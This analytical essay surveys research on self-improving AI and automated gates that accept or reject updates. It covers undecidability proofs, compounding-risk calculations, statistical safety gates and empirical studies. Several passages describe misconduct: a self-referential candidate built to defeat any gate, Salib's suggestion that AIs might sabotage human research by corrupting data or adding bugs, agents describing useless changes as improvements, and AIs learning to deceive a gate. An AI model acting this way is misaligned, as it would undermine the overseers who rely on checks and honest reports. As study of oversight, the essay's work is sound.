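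It is also unknown whether an agent would be more reluctant to modify itself if it knew how inaccurate it was. Tětek and colleagues point out that this knowledge might not help in their model, since the agent would be prone to the same mistakes when reasoning about its own inaccuracy.

Even a complete analysis would cover only one kind of agent, and it would still have to show how lost utility relates to unfriendliness. A loss of 23 out of 100 might mean an AI cures fewer diseases than it could have, or harms people on some days and helps them on others.

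### Would an AI refuse to improve itself?

Omohundro expects AI systems to protect their goals and to improve themselves, and he thinks attempts to prevent self-improvement are hopeless. The law professor Peter Salib argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that these tendencies conflict. In his view, if an AI cannot ensure that its successor will share its goals, it has the same reason to avoid building that successor as humans have to avoid building an AI they cannot control.

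Salib's argument relies on how training produces goals. Developers reward a system for one thing, but it may learn to pursue another that happened to coincide with the reward. He cites an experiment in which an AI received rewards for opening chests, each of which required a key. During training there were always more chests than keys, so every key was worth collecting. When the researchers gave the AI twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before it opened the last chest.

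The same thing could happen when an AI trains its successor. In Salib's example, an AI that its developers rewarded for making paper clips has come to value bending metal. It trains a more capable system with the same rewards, but the new system finds that casting paper clips is more efficient and comes to value casting. The developers would count this as an improvement, but the first AI has failed to pass on its goal. It cannot copy the goal into its successor because nobody knows how to read the goal out of its neural network.

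Salib thinks that recognising this danger is easier than improving an AI, and that improving an AI is easier than making sure it has the right goals. He therefore predicts that AI progress will pause at roughly human level, at least if the AI systems get to decide. He accepts that humans might continue anyway. He suggests that the AI systems might then sabotage human research by corrupting data or adding bugs, which would itself be unfriendly.

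The argument is weaker for improvements that leave the goals alone. An AI whose goal is a short, explicit formula could pass it on unchanged, and one that finds a faster, provably equivalent version of its code can safely switch to it. Salib agrees that faster hardware carries relatively little risk, though he thinks a large increase in speed might by itself lead to new goals.

His argument also requires the AI to notice the danger. In the boiler example, the first controller detects a loss of less than a thousandth, too small to affect its decision. An AI might reject every successor that looks dangerous, yet its goals could still drift over a long series of successors that look almost perfect. In a later exchange about the argument, Salib points out that a successor with different goals would not want to change back. By Omohundro's argument, it would protect its new goals as carefully as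 the first AI had protected the old ones.

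## Automated checks on each update: what they cannot guarantee

If an AI can get worse over a long series of almost perfect successors, each change needs checking. People cannot read every rewrite of a system that changes quickly, so much of the checking is done by gates, which are automatic procedures that accept or reject each proposed change. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, prove that no gate can judge every update correctly. They also show that a gate can do its job perfectly on a time-limited test while the system gets worse with every update the gate accepts.

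### A gate that must always answer

In the model, agents are programs, and an update replaces the current program p with a candidate q. Every program has a true score J, which stands for what the designers care about. In the simplest version, J(p) is 1 if p eventually outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 if p outputs anything else or runs forever. No algorithm can compute this score for every program, because such an algorithm could be used to solve the halting problem.

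The gate receives the code of p and q and must always stop with a verdict. In practice it might be a set of tests, an automated code reviewer or a reward model, which is a neural network that rates another system's outputs. Designers would like it to give two guarantees:

- Soundness: if the gate accepts q, then J(q) > J(p).
- Completeness: if J(q) > J(p), then the gate accepts q.

According to Theorem 1, no gate gives both guarantees for all programs. Soundness is strict here, so accepting an update that leaves the score unchanged also counts as an error.

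### A candidate that does the opposite

Suppose the current program p of an infusion pump never opens the valve. A program scores 1 if it gives the patient the correct rate of 5 millilitres per hour and 0 otherwise, so p scores 0. For any gate, one can write a candidate q that contains a copy of the gate and works as follows:

1. Run the gate on p and q.
2. If the gate accepts q, set the rate to 50.
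3. If the gate rejects q, set the rate to 5.

The gate always halts, so q always finishes step 1. If the gate accepts q, the patient gets an overdose and q scores 0, so the gate is not sound. If the gate rejects q, q would have given the correct dose and scored 1, so the gate is not complete. Adding a special rule for q produces a different gate, which fails on a different candidate.

Step 1 requires q to access its own code. Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that one can always write such programs. The following instruction uses a similar trick: Print these words twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print these words twice, the second time in quotation marks:" Anyone who carries it out prints the whole instruction.

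The contrarian program that Panigrahy and Sharan used against trusted AI systems works in much the same way. Moser and colleagues say that their mathematical tools are classical and that applying them to how developers check updates today is new. Theorem 1 follows directly from Rice's theorem, because with p fixed, a sound and complete gate could decide for every q whether q scores 1. The direct proof has the advantage of producing a specific candidate on which a given gate fails. It also works for other scores, such as the average reward a program earns in a simulated world, as long as the score depends only on the function the program computes and takes at least two values.

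A sound gate always rejects its own q, so the pump's valve stays shut and nobody gets an overdose. The theorem therefore implies that a designer who insists on soundness must miss an improvement, but not that anyone must install a dangerous program.

### Searching, tossing coins and keeping secrets

Instead of judging every candidate, a system could search for one good one. Theorem 2 concerns a searcher that receives the current program and the code of a generator, which can produce candidates without end. The searcher must always stop, return only real improvements, and return one whenever the generator would ever produce any. No searcher can do this for every generator, even though it may overlook some improvements as long as it finds another. A generator could produce only a candidate that runs the searcher on this same generator and then behaves as an improvement exactly when the searcher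 does not return it.

Randomness does not help either. Suppose a gate tosses coins, halts on every sequence of tosses, accepts every improvement with probability at least 2/3, and accepts any other update with probability at most 1/3. For each update, only finitely many sequences of tosses matter, so a machine could run through them all, calculate the probability of acceptance, and accept the update if this is at least 1/2. That machine would be a sound and complete gate that uses no randomness, which Theorem 1 rules out.

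Every randomised gate that always halts misjudges some update with a probability above 1/3. This doesn't prove the minimum risk ε that the universal claim needs, because the wrong verdict may be a rejection, and the result doesn't establish how often such an update comes up. For example, a gate that rejects everything misjudges every improvement with probability 1, but it never installs anything harmful.

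Keeping the gate's code secret makes it harder for an attacker to write a candidate update that defeats it, but such an update still exists. Secrecy also becomes less effective over time, because a proposer that sees enough accepted and rejected updates can learn to predict the gate's decisions. Giving the gate a memory does not solve the problem, because some candidate defeats it in each state the memory can reach. Having one AI propose updates and another review them does not help either, because a single program can simulate both.

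The theorems do not cover gates that consult a human. Moser and colleagues call this "a design lesson rather than a loophole", because it suggests basing some decisions on something outside the automated loop. But this exception does not show that human reviewers would do better. If a computer could in principle simulate a reviewer who always gives a verdict, we should expect that reviewer to misjudge some candidate too.

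### Giving up one guarantee

Either guarantee is easy to have without the other, since a gate that rejects every update is sound and one that accepts every update is complete. Neither gate is of much use. A better sound gate, like the Gödel machine, accepts an update only if it comes with a proof of improvement. Checking a finished proof takes a finite number of steps, so this gate always halts, and if its axioms are true, it accepts only improvements.

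However, the gate misses infinitely many improvements. A machine that went through all possible proofs could list every update for which the gate would accept some proof, but no machine can list exactly the real improvements. For any program m, an update could replace a program p, which runs m and outputs 1 if m halts, with a program q, which outputs 1 at once. Both score 1 if m halts, but p scores 0 if m never halts, so q is an improvement exactly when m never halts. A list of exactly the real improvements would therefore reveal every m that never halts, which would solve the halting problem. If the gate missed only finitely many improvements, adding them to the machine's list would complete it, and no machine can produce that complete list.

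In this example, designers could easily recover the missed improvements. The new program q obviously scores 1, and the hard part is proving that the old program p is bad. A gate that required only a proof that the new program scores 1 would accept q. Every program that scores 1 has such a proof, because a record of its run up to the output is enough. This gate could never lower the score, although it might sometimes replace one good program with another.

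Safety over a program's whole run is harder to verify. An automated check that requires a proof of it must reject the boiler controllers that are friendly but have no such proof.

The kind of mistake the gate makes matters for the universal claim. A sound gate may miss improvements forever, but it never accepts an update that lowers the AI's true score. As with realistic agents, this protects people only if the score captures their interests. Moser and colleagues say that their theorems do not rule out self-improvement or useful gates for restricted settings.

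### What time limits restore

Most real tests have a time limit. Let the measured score J_T be 1 if a program outputs 1 within T steps, and 0 otherwise. Unlike J, J_T can be computed by running the program for T steps.

By Theorem 3, a searcher can give both guarantees for this score if it also limits the number of candidates and the time the generator may spend on each. It runs each candidate for at most T steps and returns the first one with a higher measured score than the current program. If the generator finishes each candidate on time and at least one scores higher than the current program, the searcher will find one. The limits can differ between programs, as long as the searcher can compute them before it begins.

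The opposite-doing candidate no longer works, because it would have to run the whole search before deciding what to do. The search takes more than T steps, so the candidate misses the time limit and gets a measured score of 0.

The result extends to agents that act in a changing environment if the number of steps is fixed, there are finitely many actions and observations, and the agent's computing time at each step is limited. The probabilities and rewards must also be fractions that a computer can calculate. One can then calculate the agent's average reward exactly by going through every possible history. But there are soon too many cases to check, as with long inputs to a neural network. Engineers would then have to test a sample, which brings back the possibility of error.

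### Six tasks and three updates

Even a search that perfectly maximizes the measured score can lower the true score. Suppose a hospital program calculates doses for six patients. The benchmark allows one minute per patient, but the hospital cares only about getting the doses right. The original program gets all six doses right but takes slightly more than a minute on each, so its measured score is 0 and its true score is 6.

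Each update makes the program answer at once for one more patient but get another patient's dose wrong:

| Version | Right within a minute (measured score) | Right but late | Wrong | Right in total (true score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| After update 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| After update 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After update 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

A gate that is sound and complete for the measured score accepts all three updates, because the score rises each time. It cannot detect the losses because it stops every calculation after a minute. Moser and colleagues give the same construction for any even number of tasks, and the final program always gets half of them wrong. The construction requires no attack on the gate, and none of the programs refers to itself or to the gate.

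A single update could do more damage. Suppose the new program immediately gives the correct answer for the first patient but gets the other five wrong. The measured score rises from 0 to 1, while the true score falls from 6 to 1.

This kind of decline is limited because every dose that is right within a minute also counts as right in the true score, so the measured score never exceeds the true score. After update 3, any further accepted update must get at least four doses right, so the true score has to rise again. The gate can accept at most six updates in all, and a run of six would end with every dose right. But if a benchmark counts some wrong answers as right, its score could reach the maximum while the true score fell to zero.

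Whether the updates do any harm depends on how soon the hospital needs the dose. The true score in the theorem ignores delay, so an answer that arrives after a billion years counts as much as an immediate one. If a dose that arrives after a minute is useless, the measured score is the better guide and the updates are real improvements. The example also doesn't involve value drift, because the goal stays the same and the program only gets worse at achieving it.

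A later check with a two-minute limit would reveal the loss by scoring the four versions 6, 5, 4 and 3. Moser and colleagues recommend using a fast test for each update and repeating the evaluation with a longer limit from time to time. Operators also need to keep the old versions so that they can reverse any loss they discover. But the same construction works against any longer limit, so a two-minute limit would have its own chain of programs that get worse. It is an open question how fast a system could decline if its proposals adapted to the schedule of longer checks.

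Longer checks can reveal many more updates that make a system worse. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Gets Worse*, studied simulated agents whose opponents adapt to each change. One set of tests, on a simplified form of poker, examined updates that had seemed better in a quick check. When opponents had one step to adapt, 2.5 per cent of these updates turned out to be worse than the old version. With eight steps, 51.7 per cent did.

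### Does drift happen when nobody arranges it?

The chain of hospital programs, like the series of boiler controllers that fails on night 1,147, shows that a decline can occur, but not that it is likely. How often a real gate makes such mistakes depends on which updates the system proposes. In an example adapted from Wang and colleagues, a system has 1,000 possible policies, with values evenly spaced from 0 to 1. A test gets all of them right except for two neighbours, whose values it swaps, so its average error is about two in a million. The flaw does no harm unless the system proposes switching from the better of these neighbours to the worse one, but if that is the only switch it ever proposes, the test is wrong every time.

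In experiments with real proposals, gates often accept useless or harmful changes, yet the system still improves overall. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose up to eight changes per round to a program that classifies forest by its tree cover. A simple gate accepted the change with the largest gain on a fixed set of 2,000 examples. Over many rounds, proposals can come to fit the quirks of such a set. In 30 runs of 200 rounds each, about 19 per cent of the accepted changes brought no gain on fresh data. Even so, the final program was on average 7 percentage points better than the original.

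Sun and colleagues also tested a gate of their own, REUSE, which reveals to the proposer only which change was accepted, if any. It requires stronger evidence as the run continues, to allow for any information the proposer might have gained from earlier verdicts. Users choose a confidence level, such as 95 per cent, and the gate guarantees at least that probability that every update accepted during the run is a real improvement. It accepted roughly 270 updates in 60 runs, and none failed on fresh data. The final programs were about as good as those from the simple gate.

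This check, too, rejects some real improvements. Suppose the old and new programs differ on a tenth of 2,000 examples, and the confidence level is 95 per cent. By the paper's formula, a change in the first round needs a real gain of roughly 2.7 percentage points to have a good chance of passing. In round 200, after three accepted updates, a change needs about 6.3 points. The guarantee covers only average performance on tasks like those in the test set. Sun and colleagues leave measures of safety to future work.

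Sometimes the measured score rises while the true one barely moves. *A-Evolve-Training* (2026) describes a system that automatically trained a language model and raised the model's internal score to record highs, while its score on an external target stayed between 0.84 and 0.85. The system then put less weight on the subject it had been trying to improve. The internal score for that subject fell, but the external score did not get worse.

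A gate can also fail because it lacks the relevant information, however much time it has. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) reports a small pilot in which an AI agent edited a web page to attract more sign-ups from simulated users. The agent described all 54 of its changes as improvements, but 56 per cent of them did not increase sign-ups. A gate that relied on these descriptions accepted every change. Averaged over three runs, sign-ups started at 33, peaked at 95 and ended at 77.

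A stronger language model then acted as the gate, reading the page's full text and every change to it. Even so, 44 per cent of the updates it accepted reduced sign-ups, and it rejected 37.5 per cent of the real improvements. On another task, where success meant meeting five requirements it could check in the page itself, it made neither kind of error.

Park and Choi also tried a gate that checked the number of sign-ups directly, and sign-ups ended at an average of 113. This worked because sign-ups, unlike harm to humans in general, are easy to count.

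## How small risks add up over many modifications

A gate that is right 99.9 per cent of the time will still make mistakes if it judges thousands of updates. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* reports a similar calculation by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. He calculates that a method for keeping AI systems aligned with human intentions that starts at 99.9 per cent accuracy drops to roughly 95 per cent after 50 generations of systems and to around 60 per cent after 500. The figures are 0.999 raised to the power of 50 and 500. Unlike the theorems about undecidability, this argument gives a probability of failure.

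### The chance of never failing

Let h_n be the probability that modification n makes the system unfriendly, given that all the earlier ones went well. Then:

P(never failing) = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × (1 − h₃) × ...

For an endless series of modifications, the result depends on the sum h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + ...:

- If the sum is infinite, the probability of never failing is zero.
- If the sum is finite and no single h_n equals 1, the probability is positive.

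The first statement follows from the inequality 1 − x ≤ e^(−x). The chance of surviving the first N modifications is at most e^(−(h₁ + ... + h_N)), which shrinks to zero as the sum grows without limit.

The proof of the second uses the fact that the chance of at least one failure is never more than the sum of the individual risks. If that sum is finite, the risks from some point onwards add up to less than 1/2, so the chance of surviving all of those modifications is more than 1/2. Only finitely many modifications come before that point, and the chance of surviving them is positive because none of them is certain to fail. The chance of surviving every modification is the product of these two chances, so it is also positive.

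The table shows the probability of at least one failure for three kinds of risk:

| Risk of modification n | After 1,000 | After a million | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.1% | 63% | 100% |
| 0.001/n | 0.7% | 1.4% | 100% |
| 0.001/n² | 0.16% | 0.16% | 0.16% |

A constant risk of one in a million per modification starts much lower than a risk of 0.001/n², which begins at one in a thousand, but it is far more dangerous in the long run. With a risk of 0.001/n, failure is eventually certain, but the system would need more than 10^300 modifications to reach a 50 per cent chance of it. Whether failure is certain over infinitely many modifications may therefore matter very little for any real system.

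The formula also counts only the first failure. If people notice it in time and restore an earlier version, the system may still end up friendly.

### Separate risks and shared risks

Yudkowsky made an early version of this argument. If each self-modification has a conditionally independent chance of corrupting the AI's goals, then a billion modifications are almost certain to corrupt them. He thought that designers who relied on rough safeguards could believe they had a 40 per cent chance of success when it was close to zero.

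He thought that exact methods could avoid a new risk at each modification, because computer chips are so deterministic, and so he did not conclude that friendly AI is impossible. He did not claim that the result would be perfectly safe, since the methods might rest on a mistake. But all the modifications would share the risk of such a mistake, so it would not grow with each one as separate risks do.

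Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a proof checker uses false axioms. If it does, each modification has a 1 per cent chance of making the AI unfriendly; otherwise there is no risk. The first modification then has a risk of 0.1 per cent. The total chance of failure never exceeds 10 per cent, however many modifications follow, because the AI can become unfriendly only if the axioms are false. Each success is evidence that they are true, so h_n, the risk from the next modification, falls as the run continues. If every modification instead carried an independent risk of 0.1 per cent, the chance of failure would be 63 per cent after 1,000 modifications.

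A system can also be less safe than it looks if its checks make the same mistakes. Two checks that each miss 1 per cent of harmful changes will together miss only 0.01 per cent if their mistakes are independent, but 1 per cent if they both miss the same changes.

### Does every modification carry a minimum risk?

The product formula would prove the universal claim if someone could show that, for every design, the risks of its modifications add up to a large enough total. That total can be finite, and if ε is one in a thousand, it only has to be slightly above 0.001. If every self-improving AI made at least a million modifications, a minimum risk of just over one in a billion per modification would reach that total.

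Hardware faults give every modification some minimum risk, but it is far too small to matter. A larger minimum would have to come from self-improvement itself and apply to every design, but a system that installs only code provably equivalent to the code it replaces carries no such risk.

Self-improvement might reduce the risk of each new modification, because a more capable system may be better at checking its successor. Suppose the first modification has a one in a thousand risk of failure and each modification makes the next one 1 per cent less risky. The risks then add up to 0.1, so the system has about a 90 per cent chance of never failing.

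However, the checkers may improve too slowly to keep up with successors that are increasingly hard to check. If each modification made the next one 1 per cent riskier instead, the system would probably fail within about 210 modifications. In the worst case for imperfect optimisers, the loss that the boiler controllers accepted grew at about this rate. How the risk changes depends on the system, so a proof of the universal claim would have to show that the risks cannot fall fast enough in any design.

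### A budget for mistakes

Designers can also force the risks to fall. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace the Gödel machine's proofs with statistical tests and set a limit on the chance that the gate ever accepts a change that is not an improvement. If the limit is 5 per cent, test number n may have an error probability of:

0.05 / [n × (n + 1)]

This allows a 2.5 per cent chance of error for the first test, 0.83 per cent for the second, 0.42 per cent for the third and so on, which adds up to 5 per cent over an endless series. The limit holds even if the errors are not independent, because the chance of at least one error cannot exceed the sum of their probabilities. But each test has to remain valid whatever the earlier results were, for example by using fresh data. So, as Wu and colleagues point out, a gate with some chance of error at every attempt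 is not bound to fail eventually.

As with the REUSE gate, later changes need more evidence. Suppose a change raises the success rate by 5 percentage points, and the designers want a 90 per cent chance of accepting it. By the paper's formula, roughly 9,500 test cases are enough at the first attempt, 25,000 at the thousandth and 40,000 at the millionth. This growth is slow, but an improvement half as large takes four times as many cases, so a lot of testing is needed when only small improvements are left.

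In an experiment on a program that calculates integrals, the system proposed a new setting for the program at each of 40 rounds. One gate, which had no such budget, accepted the setting if it did better on a sample of eight tasks. In 76.5 per cent of 2,000 runs at one level of accuracy, this gate accepted at least one change that was not an improvement. A constant risk of about 3.6 per cent per round would give the same result.

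Wu and colleagues credit Feng and colleagues (2021) with an earlier form of this approach, for updates to medical prediction models. Feng and colleagues also examined how performance can gradually decline when each new version only has to be not much worse than an approved one. The statistical Gödel machine avoids this by requiring each new version to be strictly better than the current one. Its guarantee applies to a fixed measure of performance, and only if the AI cannot rewrite the tests or the record of the budget.

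### Why an AI might take more risk

Competition may give an AI a reason not to use the safest available method. In *Self-improvement races*, a post on the Center on Long-Term Risk's blog, Caspar Oesterheld argues that AI systems willing to take risks can improve faster, because they can make changes that will probably work as well as those that are guaranteed to work. A less careful rival might therefore overtake an AI that makes only changes it can prove correct.

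Suppose two AIs are in a race, and each values a future governed by its own goals at 1 and any other future at 0. If both are cautious, each wins half the time and expects 0.5. Either could make a risky modification that guarantees victory over a cautious rival but has a 40 per cent chance of corrupting its own goals. If only one takes the risk, it expects 0.6 and its rival expects 0. If both take it, each expects 0.3. Each AI therefore does better by taking the risk, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer mutual caution. If both take the risk, there is a 40 per cent chance that the winner has goals that neither AI started with.

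Oesterheld expects the problem to be worse among AI systems than among human groups, because the goals of different AIs may have much less in common. If each AI in the example valued its rival's victory at 0.8, mutual caution would be worth 0.9 to both, and neither would gain by taking the risk first. He adds that AI systems may be better than humans at negotiating compromises.

Races between rivals could well make h_n larger in practice. But they do not set a minimum h_n for every design, because an AI without rivals can spend as much time as it wants on each change.

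### A limit on imperfect classifiers

A safety gate that keeps its total risk low may reject almost every modification. *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026) tests an earlier paper's theorem about this trade-off and repeats the proof. Both papers are preprints by a single author, but the proof is short enough to check directly.

The theorem concerns gates that classify changes as safe or unsafe by their observable features. Let f_n be the gate's false acceptance rate at step n, meaning the probability that it accepts a change that is unsafe. Let a_n be the probability that it accepts a change that is safe. Scrivens would like a gate to meet two conditions:

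- The sum of all the f_n is finite, so that the total risk has a limit.
- The sum of all the a_n is infinite, so that the gate never stops accepting improvements.

According to the theorem, a classifier cannot meet both conditions if its false acceptance rate falls at least as fast as c/n^k, for some constant c and some k greater than 1. The main assumption is that any features found among safe changes also occur among unsafe ones.

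To see why, let L be the ratio between how common a set of features is among safe changes and how common it is among unsafe ones. If the features are five times as common among safe changes, L is 5. Let Y be 1 for changes that the gate accepts and 0 for those it rejects. Taking averages over the unsafe changes gives:

f = average of Y

a = average of L × Y

The second line holds because multiplying by L converts the frequencies of features among unsafe changes into their frequencies among safe ones. Hölder's inequality limits the average of a product. In one version, it becomes:

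average of L × Y ≤ (average of L³)^(1/3) × (average of Y^(3/2))^(2/3)

Since Y is always 0 or 1, Y^(3/2) is the same as Y, and its average is f. Writing C for the first factor on the right, we get:

a ≤ C × f^(2/3)

Suppose f_n = c/n². Then a_n is at most C × c^(2/3) / n^(4/3). The sum of 1/n^(4/3) is about 3.6, so the sum of the a_n is also finite. Other versions of Hölder's inequality give the same result for any k greater than 1, as long as the average of the corresponding power of L is finite.

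Suppose, for example, that the gate uses a single score for each change. The scores follow a bell curve around 0 for unsafe changes and around 1 for safe ones, both with a standard deviation of 1. C is then about 2.7. If f_n is 0.001/n², which keeps the total risk below 0.2 per cent, the expected number of improvements accepted is less than 0.1 even over infinitely many changes, so the gate will most likely never accept anything.

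### Eighty-seven improvements in a million steps

The trade-off also affects finite runs. The best gate in this example accepts every change whose score exceeds some threshold. Suppose the false acceptance rates over a million steps may add up to 1. The gate does best with the same rate at every step, one in a million, which requires a threshold of about 4.75. A safe change exceeds that threshold only about 87 times in a million, so the gate can accept at most about 87 improvements over the whole run.

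A budget of 1 allows a substantial risk. If all the proposals were unsafe, the gate would accept one of them on average, and the chance of at least one such mistake would be 63 per cent. If half were unsafe, the chance would be 39 per cent, and the gate would accept only about 44 improvements. Reducing the budget to 0.01 lowers the limit from 87 to about 2.

The limit is much higher when safe and unsafe changes are easier to tell apart. With the bell curves two standard deviations apart and a budget of 1, Scrivens calculates a limit of 95 improvements in 500 steps.

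### Exceptions to the limit

Some false acceptance rates, such as c/[n × (ln n)²] starting at n = 2, fall more slowly than c/n^k for any k above 1 and still have a finite sum. In the bell-curve example, a gate with these rates accepts infinitely many improvements, because a_n shrinks more slowly than f_n and the ratio a_n/f_n eventually grows faster than (ln n)². An imperfect classifier can therefore sometimes combine limited risk with endless improvement. This helps little in practice, because the limit for finite runs applies to every schedule. With a budget of 1, that limit rises from 87 improvements in a million steps to only about 290 in a billion.

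A more useful solution is to collect more evidence about each candidate. The derivation uses the same C at every step, so it assumes that safe and unsafe changes never become easier to tell apart. The statistical Gödel machine makes them easier to tell apart by running more tests as time goes on. It can limit its total risk and still accept improvements indefinitely, as long as it keeps finding changes with a large enough benefit and can run the tests it needs.

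The total risk also depends on how often the system proposes unsafe changes. If the share of unsafe proposals fell as 1/n², the total risk would be finite even if the gate's false acceptance rate stayed constant. An AI could achieve this by learning to make better proposals, but learning to deceive the gate would increase the risk.

### Checking that a change is small enough

A gate that never accepts an unsafe change meets the first condition automatically. Scrivens constructs one for a small neural network that steers a simulated robot past three obstacles. The network has 240 adjustable numbers, and the gate works as follows:

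1. Start with a network that steers the robot safely on a fixed set of test routes, and measure the smallest distance m between the robot and any obstacle.
2. Find a number L such that changing the network by a distance d moves the robot's path by at most L × d. (This L is unrelated to the ratio in the theorem.)
3. Accept a new network only if its distance from the original is less than m/L.

The path then moves by less than m, so the robot cannot reach an obstacle on any of these routes. In one experiment, m was 0.326 and L was about 44.6, so the gate accepted changes up to a distance of 0.0073. Checking this distance took 0.01 milliseconds, while simulating the robot took 410 milliseconds.

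The gate rejects many safe networks that are further away. By the theorem of Moser and colleagues, a gate with no false acceptances must reject some real improvements, but the second condition only requires it to keep accepting others. None of this settles whether a property such as avoiding obstacles amounts to friendliness.

Like a classifier, this gate gives yes-or-no answers based on features of the network. The theorem does not apply to it because no unsafe network lies within the permitted distance, so safe and unsafe networks do not overlap there. If safety depends only on the network's 240 numbers, there is no overlap for a gate that uses all of them, because the same network cannot be both safe and unsafe. Overlap arises when the gate relies on a summary, such as the network's average settings. I therefore read the theorem as a limit on gates with incomplete information. It does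 not show that all classification must fail, although working out the answer from the full network may take far too much computing.

### What the experiments measured

Scrivens tested 18 classifiers on random changes to the same kind of network. Only about 19 per cent of these changes left a safe network safe. Over 500 steps, one classifier accepted an average of 37 per cent of unsafe changes and 42 per cent of safe ones. Another, retrained every 50 steps, rejected everything after step 42. A deep neural network classified all its training examples correctly, but on new changes its false acceptance rates still added up to 52, while its rates of accepting safe changes added up to 66.

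All 18 count as failures in the paper, but these experiments hardly test the theorem. A few hundred steps cannot establish whether an infinite sum is finite. Most of the classifiers also had a roughly constant error rate, so their risks would add up without limit. The results do show that the classifiers were poor at recognising safe changes. On three other simulated robots, the safe and unsafe changes were less than a tenth of a standard deviation apart, which left almost no difference for the gate to detect.

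The distance check accepted all 500 changes in its main trial. All of them were safe, so a gate that accepted everything would have done just as well. The changes were also about 30 times smaller than those given to the classifiers. The check accepted no changes of that larger size in a separate comparison.

The system can move beyond one small region by retesting an improved network and using it as the new centre. Over ten successive regions, the robot's performance rose by about 10 per cent, and the check accepted no unsafe changes in five repetitions. In the run reported in detail, however, the smallest distance to an obstacle shrank from 0.357 to 0.050, which left less room for further changes. A simulated arm that had to avoid obstacles also improved, but in one of five repetitions the check accepted six unsafe changes out of 400. A correct value of L would have ruled these out on the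 tested movements, so the estimate of L was probably too low.

For networks with up to 17,408 parameters, Scrivens also calculated provable values of L. These were larger than the estimates, so the permitted changes were even smaller. Scrivens had only estimates for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7.6 billion parameters. That experiment trained about 1.3 million additional parameters in 200 steps and used ten adversarial prompts as the safety test. 158 steps passed the distance check and needed no new test. The model was tested at the other 42 steps and passed each time.

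In a second run, which used 50 prompts, the distance check passed 151 steps. The model failed the safety test in 20 of the other 49 steps and finished with a score of 0.98, which Scrivens records as not safe.

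## Systems that learn from their own output: theorems and measurements

A modification can change how a system learns as well as how it behaves. After many rewrites that each passed a test, a system might no longer learn from its mistakes or from the people who point them out. A recent theorem gives the exact condition under which a self-modifying agent keeps a guarantee that it can learn. According to a separate argument, groups of AI systems that train only on their own output must become less safe.

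### Learnability and capacity

In the standard theory of learning, a learner sees a random sample of labelled examples and picks a rule from a family of rules. The family is learnable if a large enough sample almost certainly leads the learner to a rule that makes almost as few errors as the best one in the family. The required sample size may depend on the desired accuracy and confidence, but the same size must work for every possible source of examples.

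Capacity is how flexible a family is. The usual measure is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the largest number of examples whose labels the family can match in every possible combination. If a family can match any labels on 20 examples, then a perfect match on those 20 is no evidence that it will label the 21st correctly.

*On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) applies this theory to agents that can switch to a different family. Their example uses polynomials. Suppose an infusion pump uses a patient's weight, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1, to predict whether a standard dose is safe. It calculates a polynomial of the weight and predicts "safe" if the result is positive. A polynomial of degree 1 gives a single cut-off weight, and one of degree 2 can pick out a range in the middle. With degree d, the prediction can switch between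 safe and unsafe at most d times as the weight increases.

The VC dimension of this family is d + 1. The family can match any labels on d + 1 patients of different weights, because for any d + 1 such points there is a polynomial of degree d or less that passes through them. It cannot match d + 2 patients whose labels alternate as weight increases, because that would take d + 1 switches and a polynomial of degree d or less allows at most d.

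The agent may raise the degree by one whenever this increases its utility. Suppose the utility function rewards a close fit to the records of 20 patients. A higher degree never fits these records worse and often fits them better, and at degree 19 the agent can fit them perfectly, including any typing errors. Each step increased the agent's utility, but the final rule may be useless for the next patient.

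A polynomial of degree 19 can already fit the same 20 records exactly, so rewarding fit alone would stop the growth there. Wang, Dorchen and Jin prove that capacity can grow without limit by assuming a utility function that also rewards capacity.

### When self-modification preserves learning

The theorem concerns all the rules in all the families that the agent could reach through its own decisions:

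The agent keeps its guarantee of learning if and only if the VC dimension of this whole set is finite.

If the VC dimension is finite, the standard theory supplies a sufficient sample size. If it is infinite, no sample size m is enough, because there are always 2m patients for whom some reachable rule fits every possible combination of labels. Suppose that future patients are drawn uniformly from this group and that their labels were assigned by coin tosses. After m examples, the agent has seen at most half the group and can only guess about the rest. On average, it gets at least a quarter of all predictions wrong, although some reachable rule gets every one right. Since this average is taken over all possible labellings, at least one of them must give an error rate of a quarter or more.

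Limiting each family separately is not enough. An agent that holds one fixed rule at a time always has a VC dimension of zero, but if it can replace that rule with any other, the set of rules it can reach is unlimited.

An agent that loses the guarantee may still learn. If it prefers low-degree polynomials and chooses a higher degree only when the data strongly support it, it can eventually learn any polynomial rule, but no single sample size is enough for all of them. A machine with a fixed memory of M bits can hold at most 2^M different rules, so its VC dimension is at most M. For one gigabyte, this limit is about 8 billion, so the guarantee technically still holds but may require an impractical amount of data. In practice, the size of the capacity relative to the available data matters most.

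### A test and a limit

Wang, Dorchen and Jin propose a gate with two conditions. Before looking at the validation data, a separate sample kept for testing, the designers fix a family of permitted rules with a VC dimension of at most K. They also work out a margin g such that, with high probability, the error rate of every permitted rule on the validation data is within g of its true error rate. The gate accepts a change only if:

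1. The new rule's error rate on the validation data is lower than the old rule's by at least 2g + t, where t is the smallest real gain the designers want.
2. All the rules in the agent's new family are permitted ones.

The test may overstate the old rule's error rate and understate the new rule's, each by as much as g, so an apparent gain of 2g + t guarantees a real gain of at least t.

Suppose K is 10 and the designers want 95 per cent confidence in the validation data. Ignoring constant factors in the formula, about 130,000 examples reduce g to 1 percentage point. If t is also 1 point, a change must look at least 3 points better to pass. If the first rule is wrong 30 per cent of the time and the best permitted rule 10 per cent, the gate can accept at most 20 changes.

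The designers can use the same validation data for every change because the margin applies to all permitted rules at once, so the changes share a single risk that the data are misleading. If unfriendliness meant only making more errors than the first version, this gate would refute the universal claim, since designers could make the risk as small as they liked by collecting more data.

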